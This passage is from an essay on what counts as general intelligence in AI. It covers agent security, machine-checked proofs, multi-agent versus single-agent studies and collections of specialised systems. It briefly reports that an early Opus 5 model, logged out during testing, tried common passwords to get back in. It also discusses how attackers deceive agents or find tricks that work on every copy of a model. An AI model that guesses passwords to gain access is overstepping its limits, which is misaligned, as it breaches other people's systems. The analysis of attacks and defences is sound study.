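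The separation also doesn't make the data true. If a quotation wrongly lists a hall's capacity as 300, the quarantined model can copy the number correctly and the interpreter can follow every rule, but the hall will still be too small for the guests. The agent therefore still has to judge whom to believe, even though good design can limit what it can do when deceived.

### Why working code may not be secure

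What an agent builds also has to be secure. A programmer who writes an online shop has to make sure that customers can buy things and that nobody can read other customers' card numbers. Ordinary tests mostly cover the first requirement and easily miss rare failures. These failures are only a nuisance to ordinary users, but an attacker will look for them.

Software written by people sets a low standard for security. When Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in open-source projects, the model reported 23,019 and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 90.6% were real, although only 62.4% were as serious as the model had said. The same skill can help an agent review its own code before anyone uses it, but finding thousands of flaws doesn't show that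 it has found them all.

An agent also has to respect the security of other people's systems, even when this makes its task harder. According to Anthropic's system card, an early version of Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service during testing and tried common passwords to get back in. Anthropic describes such cases as very rare. A human contractor who did this might lose the contract even if the work was excellent.

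### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

A machine-checked proof covers every possible input to a program. If it shows that no input can cause a crash, an attacker can't find one by trying more often. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing such proofs is one of the best uses for language models, since the checker catches their mistakes. The main obstacle to such proofs had been the years of expert work they required.

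Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that this obstacle had become much smaller. Anthropic had worked with a company called Theorem, using Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

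EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains how the researchers turned 239 existing fuzz tests into proofs. Each proof shows that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of a proof checker called Rocq verified them. The work took a few weeks, during which Claude also found and patched bugs, including some that nobody had noticed for years.

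Proofs can cover far more inputs than testing can. A computer that tried a billion inputs a second would need about 10^22 years to try every 16-byte input. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports proofs totaling 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million lines per library. Nobody needs to read them all, but a user has to trust the checker, the statement it checked, and the description of the computer that runs the program.

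A proof can fall short in the last two. The statement proved here is only that the program doesn't crash, and a program that never crashes can still accept the wrong password. The proofs also cover only the parts of each library that the 239 tests reach, and they assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory and a model of Linux on a RISC-V chip. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for a complete Linux program on the far more common x86 family, which is harder to model. Both projects worked on compiled code, so their users don't have to trust the compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the chip.

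Verified code can also depend on software that has bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and finding a memory error in the runtime, the supporting software on which the verified program depended. According to the full result, quoted in jmason.ie's post of the same name (2026), 105 million runs found no memory errors in the application code, and both of the bugs that did turn up were outside what the proofs covered. This is encouraging about proofs, but an attacker can exploit a bug in any part of the system.

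Stating the right property is difficult too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined CLEVER, a benchmark for writing programs together with proofs that they are correct, and judged the reference specification arguably wrong in 80 of its 161 entries. Specialists had written these specifications for small, self-contained problems. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. They have a commercial interest in that work, but the CLEVER results support their argument. A system that is supposed to do arbitrary tasks therefore still faces the difficulty of working out what the client needs.

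Nobody has a comparable proof for the language model inside an agent. The property "isn't deceived" is harder to state formally than "doesn't crash". But developers can put ordinary software between the model and its tools, as CaMeL does, and try to prove that this software always enforces its rules.

### Aren't people deceived too?

People fall for scams every day, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Even a brilliant scientist may click on a fraudulent link. A definition that requires an AI system to resist every deception seems to require more than intelligence, and perhaps more than is possible.

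The objection is right about perfect resistance, and the fair comparison is again with a trained person who has the usual checks. But being equally easy to fool in a single encounter doesn't make the system and the person equally safe, for two reasons.

Copies of a model share its weaknesses. Suppose 10,000 firms each employ a clerk, and any given trick fools 1 clerk in 100. A fraudster who tries one trick on all of them fools about 100. Then suppose the firms replace their clerks with copies of one agent, and each trick has a 1% chance of working on that agent. A fraudster who tests 200 tricks on a private copy has an 87% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it on all 10,000 firms. Differences in the firms' software would protect some of them, but the Go results show that a weakness can carry over even between programs from different developers.

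The other reason is that attacks on software cost very little to repeat. An attacker profits on average when the success rate is higher than the cost of an attempt divided by the gain from a success. A con artist who spends a day worth $200 on each attempt to steal $1,000 needs to succeed more than 1 time in 5. If automated attempts cost one cent each, the threshold falls to 1 in 100,000. People also notice when strangers keep trying to trick them, and they warn their colleagues. An agent that starts each conversation without memory of earlier ones can't notice repeated attempts or warn others about them unless its developers monitor attacks for it.

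Having identical copies also helps the defender, because a developer can repair all of them with one update, while clerks have to be trained individually. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 shows how much such a repair can help. In Go, however, attackers found a way around every repair, using a fraction of the resources that the repair had required.

Tseng and colleagues suggest two standards that would also suit a definition of general intelligence. The system shouldn't make mistakes that people could easily avoid, and finding a reliable way to beat it shouldn't be easy. KataGo failed both, since amateurs can learn to defend ring-shaped groups. A system can meet these standards without resisting every deception, but testing for them requires people who try to make the system fail and a statement of how much time, money and access they had. A result such as "no successful attack in a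 month by ten skilled people" is more useful than "99% secure" because a buyer can compare it with the attackers they expect to face.

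## Could a collection of specialised systems count as generally intelligent?

The requirements so far apply to "the system", which could mean one trained model or hundreds of programs connected together. Published definitions differ on whether a collection of programs can qualify.

### The wording of the definitions

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence in the plural, as "highly autonomous systems". On a natural reading, a collection of separate programs would qualify if together they outperformed people at most paid work.

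Surveys of AI researchers also refer to machines in the plural. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) uses the same definition. The 2017 survey also includes the phrase "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task", which allows a different machine for each job. The word "unaided" excludes human help, but the wording doesn't exclude a collection of specialised systems.

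*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, requires a "single unified software system" that passes several tests. In one, the system must answer at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject of a large question set, and 90% on average. In another, it must solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. The fine print, which Mantic reproduces, adds that the system must "not simply be cobbled together as a set of sub-systems". It counts as unified if it can, for example, explain its reasoning on a question or describe its progress while it assembles a model.

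The requirement for a single, unified system makes up for a short list of tests. Without it, a developer could pass by connecting separate programs, one for each test. If one system has to pass them all, success is better evidence that it can do other things too. The requirement matters less when a judge sets unforeseen tasks. It also excludes less than it seems to, because a well-connected collection might count as unified if it included a language model that could use the other programs' records to explain their work and report their progress.

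### The parts of a composition

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, describe a group of agents that writes a financial analysis. The work has five parts:

1. Splitting the task. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides the job into finding documents, extracting figures and analysing them.
2. Routing. Agent A decides which agent gets each piece.
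3. Specialist work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue, and agent D writes and runs code to find trends.
4. Handoffs. The figures from C and the news from B go to D.
5. Assembling the result. Agent A turns everything into a summary.

Suppose a client now asks whether to accept a small family vineyard as repayment of a debt, a question the system's designers didn't anticipate. Agent A may split the task as it would for a listed company and send B to look for filings that don't exist. Even if A works out that the vines need to be valued, no agent can value them, and the router has to detect this instead of picking the closest match. A specialist may also produce a confident result from material it can't interpret. C, for example, might report the number of bottles in the cellar as revenue.

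Information can be lost when one system passes results to another. If B discovers that the vineyard will lose its water rights in two years, but can pass only figures to D, D's analysis will omit the problem. Finally, A may add up the values of the land, the wine and the brand without allowing for the loss of water, which would reduce all three.

The parts' success rates multiply, as they do for the steps of a long task. If each of the five parts independently works 98% of the time on familiar tasks, the whole works about 90% of the time. If each works 80% of the time on unfamiliar tasks, the whole works only about 33% of the time. Someone working alone has to do the same five things, but can remember the water rights without an agreed format.

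### Services that develop other services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the fullest case for collections of specialised systems. It proposes "comprehensive AI services", each of which does a limited kind of task, such as translating text.

Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of the space, and gaps are regions for which nobody has developed a service yet. Software could match a task to the nearest service by representing both as lists of numbers, much as online shops match a search to products.

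The most important service is the one that develops new services. It interprets a request, suggests ways to meet it, asks for clarification, builds and tests a system, and upgrades it later. A task that no existing service covers goes to this one, which takes longer to deliver and needs a fuller description of what the client wants. In the vineyard example, it would build an agent that appraises vines.

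Drexler argues that AI can eventually do this development work because AI research consists of human tasks, and AI will come to automate all human tasks. The conclusion follows, but the second premise assumes, without showing, that AI can cover the whole range of tasks. The argument does show how a collection of systems could be general if AI can automate every task one at a time.

A specialised service can have broad knowledge. A translation service only turns one text into another, but doing this well may require knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry. Drexler also points out that organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations overlap little, so different people can learn them at the same time, and he expects machines to benefit from the same division.

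In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, written four years after the report, Drexler judges that the abstract model still fits well, though language models turned out very different from anything the report anticipated. In 2019, separate networks recognised faces, played Go and translated. A single language model now handles many different tasks, which makes a collection of specialised systems look less necessary than it did.

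### A patchwork of agents

Tomašev and colleagues think general competence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Their argument is mainly economic. The best models cost too much for most tasks, so firms buy cheaper specialised agents and then need an orchestrator, which is software that directs work among them. Shared protocols make this easier by letting agents from different companies exchange requests. The network might become general gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator, and people might not notice because nobody had set out to build it.

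This route is plausible, but the paper's description of individual models is out of date. It relied partly on most models having time horizons of under three hours on software tasks, and METR now measures horizons of up to 27 hours. In the financial example, one current model with a search tool, a document reader and a way to run code could do the work of all four agents.

Tomašev and colleagues would recognise a network of systems as a patchwork AGI if it routinely solved tasks that no member could solve alone, across enough kinds of cognitive work. This test measures how much the members gain by working together, which isn't quite the same as how general the network is. A network that includes a strong general model could handle nearly everything, even though the other members may add little.

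The network might also include people. If it sets its own goals and hires people only for narrow jobs, such as those that need hands, Tomašev and colleagues would count it as an AGI "in a weaker sense". It wouldn't count under the surveys' wording, which requires the machines to be unaided.

### Are human experts any less fragmented?

In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) defends collections of specialised systems by comparing them with people. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) had argued that intelligence means doing "more with less", as when physicists use the inverse square law for both gravity and electricity. They contrasted this with "vast assemblages of diverse calculators". Kilov replies that most human expertise is closer to such an assemblage.

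Kilov draws on evidence that human expertise can be narrow and brittle. Radiologists, who search images for a living, are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Neurologists do poorly on heart cases. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the better players had more trouble adapting. Garry Kasparov beat one opponent 4–0 at chess but only drew 3–3 about a month later, when both players had computers to calculate tactics. Kilov concludes that if such skill counts as intelligence in people, then an "archipelago" of millions of specialised modules should count too.

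A task-based definition can count a collection of specialised systems as generally intelligent, since it ignores how a system works inside. It still leaves open whether the collection could do tasks nobody foresaw, and one of Kilov's own examples suggests that this would be hard. In 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read about a general who divides an army into small groups that converge on a fortress. They then asked them how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

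In one experiment, where nobody said that the story was relevant, 3 of 15 people found the solution. In another, where the researchers told people to use the story as a hint, everyone found it. People had the right knowledge and could apply it, but without the hint most didn't realise that it applied. In a collection of specialised systems, a router would do the hint's job of matching the task to the right knowledge. A collection with only weak links between its systems would face the same difficulty on every unfamiliar task, with nobody to give the hint.

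People also learn. A neurologist who is bad at cardiology can retrain as a cardiologist, so a fair comparison requires a collection that can add new specialised systems.

### A mathematical case for specialists

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, try to prove that a group of specialists learns more efficiently than a single model. They assume that real tasks come in K kinds. Examples of one kind vary in only a few ways, or dimensions (d), while all the kinds together need many more (D). With N training examples, and leaving out constants, the errors are roughly

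single model: N^(−1/D)

K specialists: K × (N/K)^(−1/d)

With 100 million examples, ten kinds of task, D = 20 and d = 4, the single model's error is 0.40 and the specialists' error is 0.18. The gap widens as the number of examples grows.

The comparison underestimates the single model. Its formula describes a learner that needs examples throughout all 20 dimensions, but the paper assumes that the examples occupy only ten thin regions of that space. A single program could answer each question by copying the answer from the most similar example in the whole collection. With enough examples, the most similar one would nearly always be of the right kind, so the program's error would shrink about as fast as the specialists', without any router.

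Liao and colleagues also argue that a single model has to compromise between tasks, a problem they call the Average Trap. If a model had only one parameter, which worked best at 2 for chess and at 8 for translation, no setting would suit both. But a model with two parameters can use one for each task, and modern models have billions. The argument holds for a model that is too small for its tasks or can't tell them apart, but it is much weaker for the very large models the paper considers elsewhere, which have enough capacity to fit all their training data.

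The main result assumes that somebody has sorted the tasks perfectly and that the router makes almost no mistakes. Liao and colleagues then add the expected loss from routing mistakes, which is the chance of choosing the wrong specialist times the loss from doing so. They assume that specialists have almost nothing in common, so a wrong choice causes a large loss. For a router that is itself a neural network, their upper limit on the chance of a wrong choice is proportional to √(K/M), where K is the number of specialists and M is the number of examples used to train the router. Going from 10 specialists to 1,000 therefore takes 100 times as many routing examples to keep the same limit.

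They infer that there is a best number of specialists, because too few don't specialise enough and too many make routing unreliable. That is sensible, but both sources of error in their formula grow with K, the number of specialists, so the conclusion also needs the assumption that dividing tasks more finely makes each kind of task simpler.

A bigger problem for arbitrary tasks is that K is fixed in advance. The vineyard question may belong to none of the K kinds, in which case no choice the router makes would be correct. The derivation therefore can't show that specialists would handle unforeseen tasks.

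### Kludges and tasks that don't come apart

In its 2013 post, MIRI imagined a team combining many of the best narrow programs into a "Kludge AI" that would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most others. MIRI noted that individual people's abilities are similarly uneven, but argued that the Kludge AI would not be generally intelligent, because it couldn't necessarily solve "somewhat-arbitrary problems in somewhat-arbitrary environments" or apply what it learned in one field to another.

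MIRI's objection is about what such a collection could do, and MIRI says only that it would not "yet" be general, which allows for a later one that is. The first half of the objection would not apply to a later kludge that could solve arbitrary problems. A task-based definition would require the kludge to transfer learning between fields only if some of the tasks required it.

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubts that a collection of specialised systems could become generally intelligent and still compete with a unified system, because many complex tasks don't divide neatly. For example, while writing the comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, repeatedly revise it, and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. It's hard to see how an "understanding" service could pass that impression to an "essay-writing" service.

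Ngo objects only to modules whose roles people have to specify or understand, because systems that learn their own internal organisation usually do better. People also use the same faculties for most of what they do. If a thousand services all need to understand language and plan ahead, developing those abilities once and sharing them would be more efficient. Language models have largely taken this approach since 2019. This suggests that collections of specialised systems are less efficient, but one could still meet the definition within its budget.

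### Must the router itself be general?

Ngo also argues that combining modules for new tasks would take "a broad understanding of the world". One can turn this into a general argument against collections:

1. To do any task, a collection has to work out what the task requires and which of its parts can supply it.
2. Doing this for every task takes broad understanding.
3. The router must therefore be generally intelligent, and the specialists are only its tools.

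If this is right, no collection made up entirely of specialised systems could be generally intelligent.

The third step is mistaken because a system can have breadth without skill. A hospital nurse can send a patient to a cardiologist without being able to treat heart disease. A router likewise needs basic information about every kind of task, but it may do few of them well enough to meet the definition alone. The collection can then meet the definition even if the router doesn't.

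The understanding also doesn't have to be in one place. No single brain cell understands English, and many simple parts might together choose the right specialist, so the second step shows only that the collection as a whole has broad understanding. But this reply makes "specialised" mean less. Ngo points out that if a service needn't do a specific, known task, each lobe of the brain could count as a service.

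Instead of understanding a task, a system could try every specialist and check the results. This works when the right specialist exists and a program can verify the result, as with a computer-checked proof. It takes far more computation when a task needs several specialists in sequence, since 1,000 specialists can form a billion chains of three. It fails when nobody can easily check the result, as with most advice.

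Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could instead find and hire one another in a market, without a central orchestrator. But each agent would have to predict accurately which tasks it can do. Suppose 1,000 specialists each wrongly offer to do 1% of the tasks they can't do, and their errors are independent. When none of them can do a task, an average of ten will offer anyway, and the chance that at least one does is over 99.99%. Past results can help a buyer choose between offers on familiar work, but they are of little use for a new kind of task.

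The router argument is therefore weak for known tasks and fairly strong for unforeseen ones. To answer the vineyard question, something in the collection has to work out that water rights matter and that no existing specialist covers them. That takes the kind of understanding people usually mean when they call a system general.

### Generality in the process that builds specialists

Drexler can accept much of this. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a January 2019 workshop, Drexler (2019) writes that "Automated service development is general intelligence". On this view, a collection is general because it can produce any specialised system it lacks. Drexler and Ngo still disagree about whether the development process could also consist of limited services and, if so, whether it would be as effective as a unified agent.

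Whether the process counts depends on who does the work, as with a company that keeps retraining its model. The collection gets credit for the vine-valuing agent if it builds the agent without help before the client has to decide, but if human engineers build it, the credit goes to the company. The 2017 survey's phrase "machines could be built" is less strict, because it sets no deadline for building them.

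Some current systems already work this way on a small scale. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes OpenAI's model playing unfamiliar games while able to write and run code. In a maze with guards, the model first wrote a program to find routes. It later wrote one for combat and another to predict where patrols would move, and checked their predictions against what happened in the game. The specialists were ordinary programs, but a general model decided which ones to write. The example supports both Drexler's idea that a system can fill its own gaps and Ngo's suspicion that whatever fills them has to be general.

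### Don't firms already do this?

A firm can design and sell an airliner even though nobody in it could do the whole job. Drexler cites organisations as evidence that superhuman competence comes from dividing labour, and Tomašev and colleagues compare a patchwork AGI to a corporation. They add that AI agents could coordinate better than employees. Agents can exchange information much faster, may be copies of the same model, and can all deal directly with one coordinator, which reduces the need for layers of management.

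Firms show that a collection can be more capable than any of its members, but they are poor evidence about collections of narrow systems because every employee is already generally intelligent. An accountant who receives a bill for beehives can tell that it's unusual, ask a colleague what it's for and learn the tax rules for bees. A translation program that receives the same bill will only translate it. Employees constantly use their general intelligence to fix badly divided tasks, misdirected requests and poor handoffs, and much of this work isn't in anyone's job description.

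A firm is better compared to a group of general models that have each specialised through training, instructions or tools. Such a group could plausibly count as generally intelligent, and the router argument does not count against this, since any member could act as the router. How well such groups perform compared with a single model is a separate, empirical question.

### Where does one system end?

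A single model may itself be a collection of specialised parts. In one translation system that Drexler describes, a managing component sends pieces of each sentence to a few of several thousand small expert networks, which specialised on their own during training. Liao and colleagues distinguish this design, called a mixture of experts, from a group of agents. The experts work within one pass through the model, while agents have separate parameters and can each take many steps. The two designs are engineered differently, but a user who sees only the results can't tell them apart.

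The outer boundary is no clearer, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players must explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games before launch, and people can solve all of them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. A model's score depends on which levels it completes and how its number of actions compares with the baseline.

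ARC Prize ran Astra with two scaffolds. The standard one, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
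| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Both columns show the same model. More effort raised the score a great deal with the standard scaffold but made almost no difference with the other. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% figure.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games with the standard scaffold and 38.3% with the two settings on. The standard scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

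ARC Prize uses the standard scaffold to compare models under equal conditions, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The higher score is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use Astra, because OpenAI provides these features in its products. It is also the fairer comparison with people, who didn't have to forget their reasoning after each move. The runs in which Astra wrote its own software are harder to compare with human play, since the human players had no computer to program.

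A task-based definition judges everything that works on the task without human help, including any router. Testers should decide what the system includes before the test and give every task to that same system. A collection of specialised systems can then count as one system, as long as no person adds a specialist between tasks or switches scaffolds to suit the next test. The collection may add specialists itself.

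A score of 99.9% doesn't make even this whole package an AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which is strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games efficiently. But the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, while the vineyard question has no levels and no signal of success.

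### Why separate feats don't add up

People who argue that AGI has arrived sometimes point to a list of achievements by different systems. Suppose three systems each succeed on 95% of tasks in their own field (maths, law or engineering) and 30% in the other two. A list of the best result in each field shows 95% everywhere. But a user who has only one of the systems, and equal numbers of tasks from each field, succeeds only 52% of the time.

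Connecting the three systems through a router can close this gap, but only to the extent that the router picks the right system for each task. If it does so 80% of the time, the collection succeeds on 82% of tasks. A task that needs all three skills also depends on handoffs between the systems, which separate tests don't measure. Someone has to build the collection and test it as a whole before we can credit it with its members' separate abilities.

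AGI Society describes a real case. In September 2026, soon after Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI's models can do, but Astra didn't find it.

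The charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so the two models might qualify together. They would still have to be "highly autonomous" as a pair, which depends on who chose the problem, passed the proof from one model to the other and decided when the work was finished. If OpenAI's staff did these things, the pair relied on humans to coordinate it. A test of the pair would give the models the problem and let them divide the work.

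## Do collections of specialised systems or single general models perform better?

A collection of specialised systems has to win back whatever it loses in coordination. Suppose a task has five steps. A router picks the right specialists 95% of the time, each of the four handoffs between them works 98% of the time, and each specialist gets its step right 97% of the time. If all these chances are independent, the collection succeeds with probability

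0.95 × 0.98⁴ × 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.75

One general model doing the five steps needs no router or handoffs. It succeeds 73% of the time if it is 94% accurate per step, and 77% of the time at 95%. The two approaches tie when the general model is about 94.5% accurate per step. At that point, the specialists make little more than half as many mistakes per step, but errors in routing and handoffs offset that advantage.

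Even perfect specialists would succeed only 88% of the time here, because routing and handoffs sometimes fail. A general model that is more than 97.4% accurate per step would therefore beat any specialists connected this way.

The example leaves out cost, speed and error recovery. A specialist may cost far less to run, several specialists can work at once, and a second system may catch a mistake that a single model would miss. A single model may also lose track of its earlier work. These effects could favour either approach, so answering the question requires experiments.

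### Where teams helped and where they hurt

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave single agents and teams the same tools, the same prompts and a similar total budget for reasoning. They tested four kinds of team:

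- Independent agents work separately, and software joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents exchange messages.

The table gives average success rates for the single agent and two of the teams.

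| Tasks | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents on office work (66%) and web research (35%). Across all six benchmarks, though, they averaged 48% compared with the single agent's 47%, and took 26 turns per task compared with its seven.

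The records of individual runs show why the results differ so much. In the financial tasks, one agent could read the regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. A single agent had to do this work in sequence, and its research was narrower and shallower. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the stone into place and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe is instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful.

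Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. The break-even calculation points the same way, because a team has less to gain when a single agent is already strong. But the threshold explains little of their own results. Single agents did almost equally well on financial analysis and command-line work, yet a centralised team nearly doubled the success rate on financial analysis and lowered it by a fifth on command-line work. The statistical term behind the threshold is also no longer significant once the analysis allows for the data coming from only six benchmarks. How easily the work can be divided seems to matter more than how well a single agent does on it.

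Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They compared a single agent with a team made up of an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that operated the database and an adviser on company policy. They ran about 7,950 simulated conversations with six models. In their main analysis, of four of the models, the team's success rate was on average 28 points lower than the single agent's (95% confidence interval 12 to 44 points). In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would do better, it did worse by 13 and 22 points. With no limit on its budget, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

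This team had a serious design flaw. Its orchestrator made plans without seeing the tool descriptions, which only the database agent had. When the orchestrator ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order in a different form about three quarters of the time. This fell short of a standard Yang and Shi had registered, but they reported the team as built instead of repairing it and rerunning the study. The 28-point loss is therefore the result for one poorly connected team, and a better one might lose by much less, though a single agent can't have this flaw at all.

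### Is it teamwork or extra computing?

A team usually makes many more calls to a model than a single agent does, and more calls improve results even without teamwork. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies to separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra calls. A team had beaten one attempt by a single model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when the single model could make several attempts and combine them, for example by voting. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than baselines that combined attempts in this way or had a matched budget.

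One of the nine studies shows clearly that extra attempts improved accuracy and that debate then undid part of the gain. Averaged over 14 pairings of model and benchmark, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a simple vote among five agents before they debated 74.7%, and a debate among the same five agents 71.5%. Comparing only the single attempt with the debate would wrongly suggest that the debate helped.

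The debate also costs more than the vote. With K agents and T rounds, in which each agent reads the others' latest messages, a debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers, where r is the share of a call's tokens that the answer takes up. For five agents, two rounds and an r of one half, that is 20 answers.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of how discussion can lower accuracy. Suppose that in each round 30% of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, while 10% of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. Accuracy then moves towards 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10), or 75%, whether the agents start at 60% and improve or start at 90% and get worse. This is another reason why strong models may gain less from teams than weak ones do.

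Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical argument for single agents. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that agents write on the basis of C. A message can leave out information about Y but can't add any that wasn't in C, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that makes perfect use of C can therefore do at least as well as one that sees only M. The water rights in the vineyard example are the kind of detail a message can lose.

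The experiments used questions that require several linked facts, and gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens. At 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%, a debating team 38.0% and a team working in sequence 37.6%. The debating team won at 100 tokens, by 37% to 29%, but that limit allows hardly any reasoning. The main finding, based on models from 2025, is that the teams added little.

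The theoretical argument has two limits. Real models don't make perfect use of a long or cluttered record, so a good summary from another agent may help more than the full text. The argument also assumes that every agent starts from the same information. Suppose three agents each hold one secret digit, 0 or 1, and the question is whether the sum is odd. One or two of them can only guess, but all three can answer with certainty by sharing their digits.

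Agents that work together have to share their information and use it correctly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for some four-option questions among several copies of an open model and had them debate. The copies scored below the 25% expected from guessing and below a control group that received messages with mismatched content.

### What goes wrong in a team

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined runs from seven popular frameworks for building teams. Six experts worked out a list of 14 kinds of failure, and a language model then used it to label 1,642 records. The failures fall into three groups:

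- System design accounts for about 44%. Agents repeat steps they have already done, ignore part of the request or don't know when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents accounts for about 32%. Agents drift from the task, fail to ask for clarification, or act against their own reasoning.
- Poor checking accounts for about 24%. Agents finish too early, or approve work that is wrong.

The three most common failures are repeating steps, acting against one's own reasoning and not knowing when to stop. They make up about 41% of the total, but a single agent can fail in these ways too. The taxonomy therefore describes how teams fail without showing that teamwork caused each failure. Clearer roles and a final check of the whole result improved one of the frameworks with the same model, so organisation was part of the problem, but many failures remained.

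Some failures are simple formatting errors. *MASLab* (2025) tested a framework called AgentVerse, in which one step requires a list of agents in a fixed format. With a small model from Alibaba, 57% of the failures on a set of maths problems came from badly formatted output and 43% from wrong answers. Newer models follow formats far better, so this figure is probably out of date, but every handoff still needs a format that both sides can read.

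Liao and colleagues, who made the mathematical case for specialists described earlier, accept that teams of specialised systems often fail. They blame pipelines that designers fix in advance, and expect better results from systems that choose their connections to suit the task. They may be right, but the claim is difficult to test because any team that fails can be described as badly connected.

### Specialists that really differ

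Nearly all of this evidence concerns copies of one general model, or models of the same kind, with different instructions. Telling a model that it is a policy adviser doesn't give it knowledge that the other copies lack. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that teams are easiest to justify when their members differ substantively, for example in their models, sensors, permissions or expertise. The experiments provide a good deal of evidence about the overhead of coordination but little about what true specialists could contribute.

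Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams that mixed stronger and weaker models. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model, while decentralised mixed teams scored two points higher. But the weaker models were still general models, so better evidence comes from fields where someone has built a specialised system and compared it with a general one.

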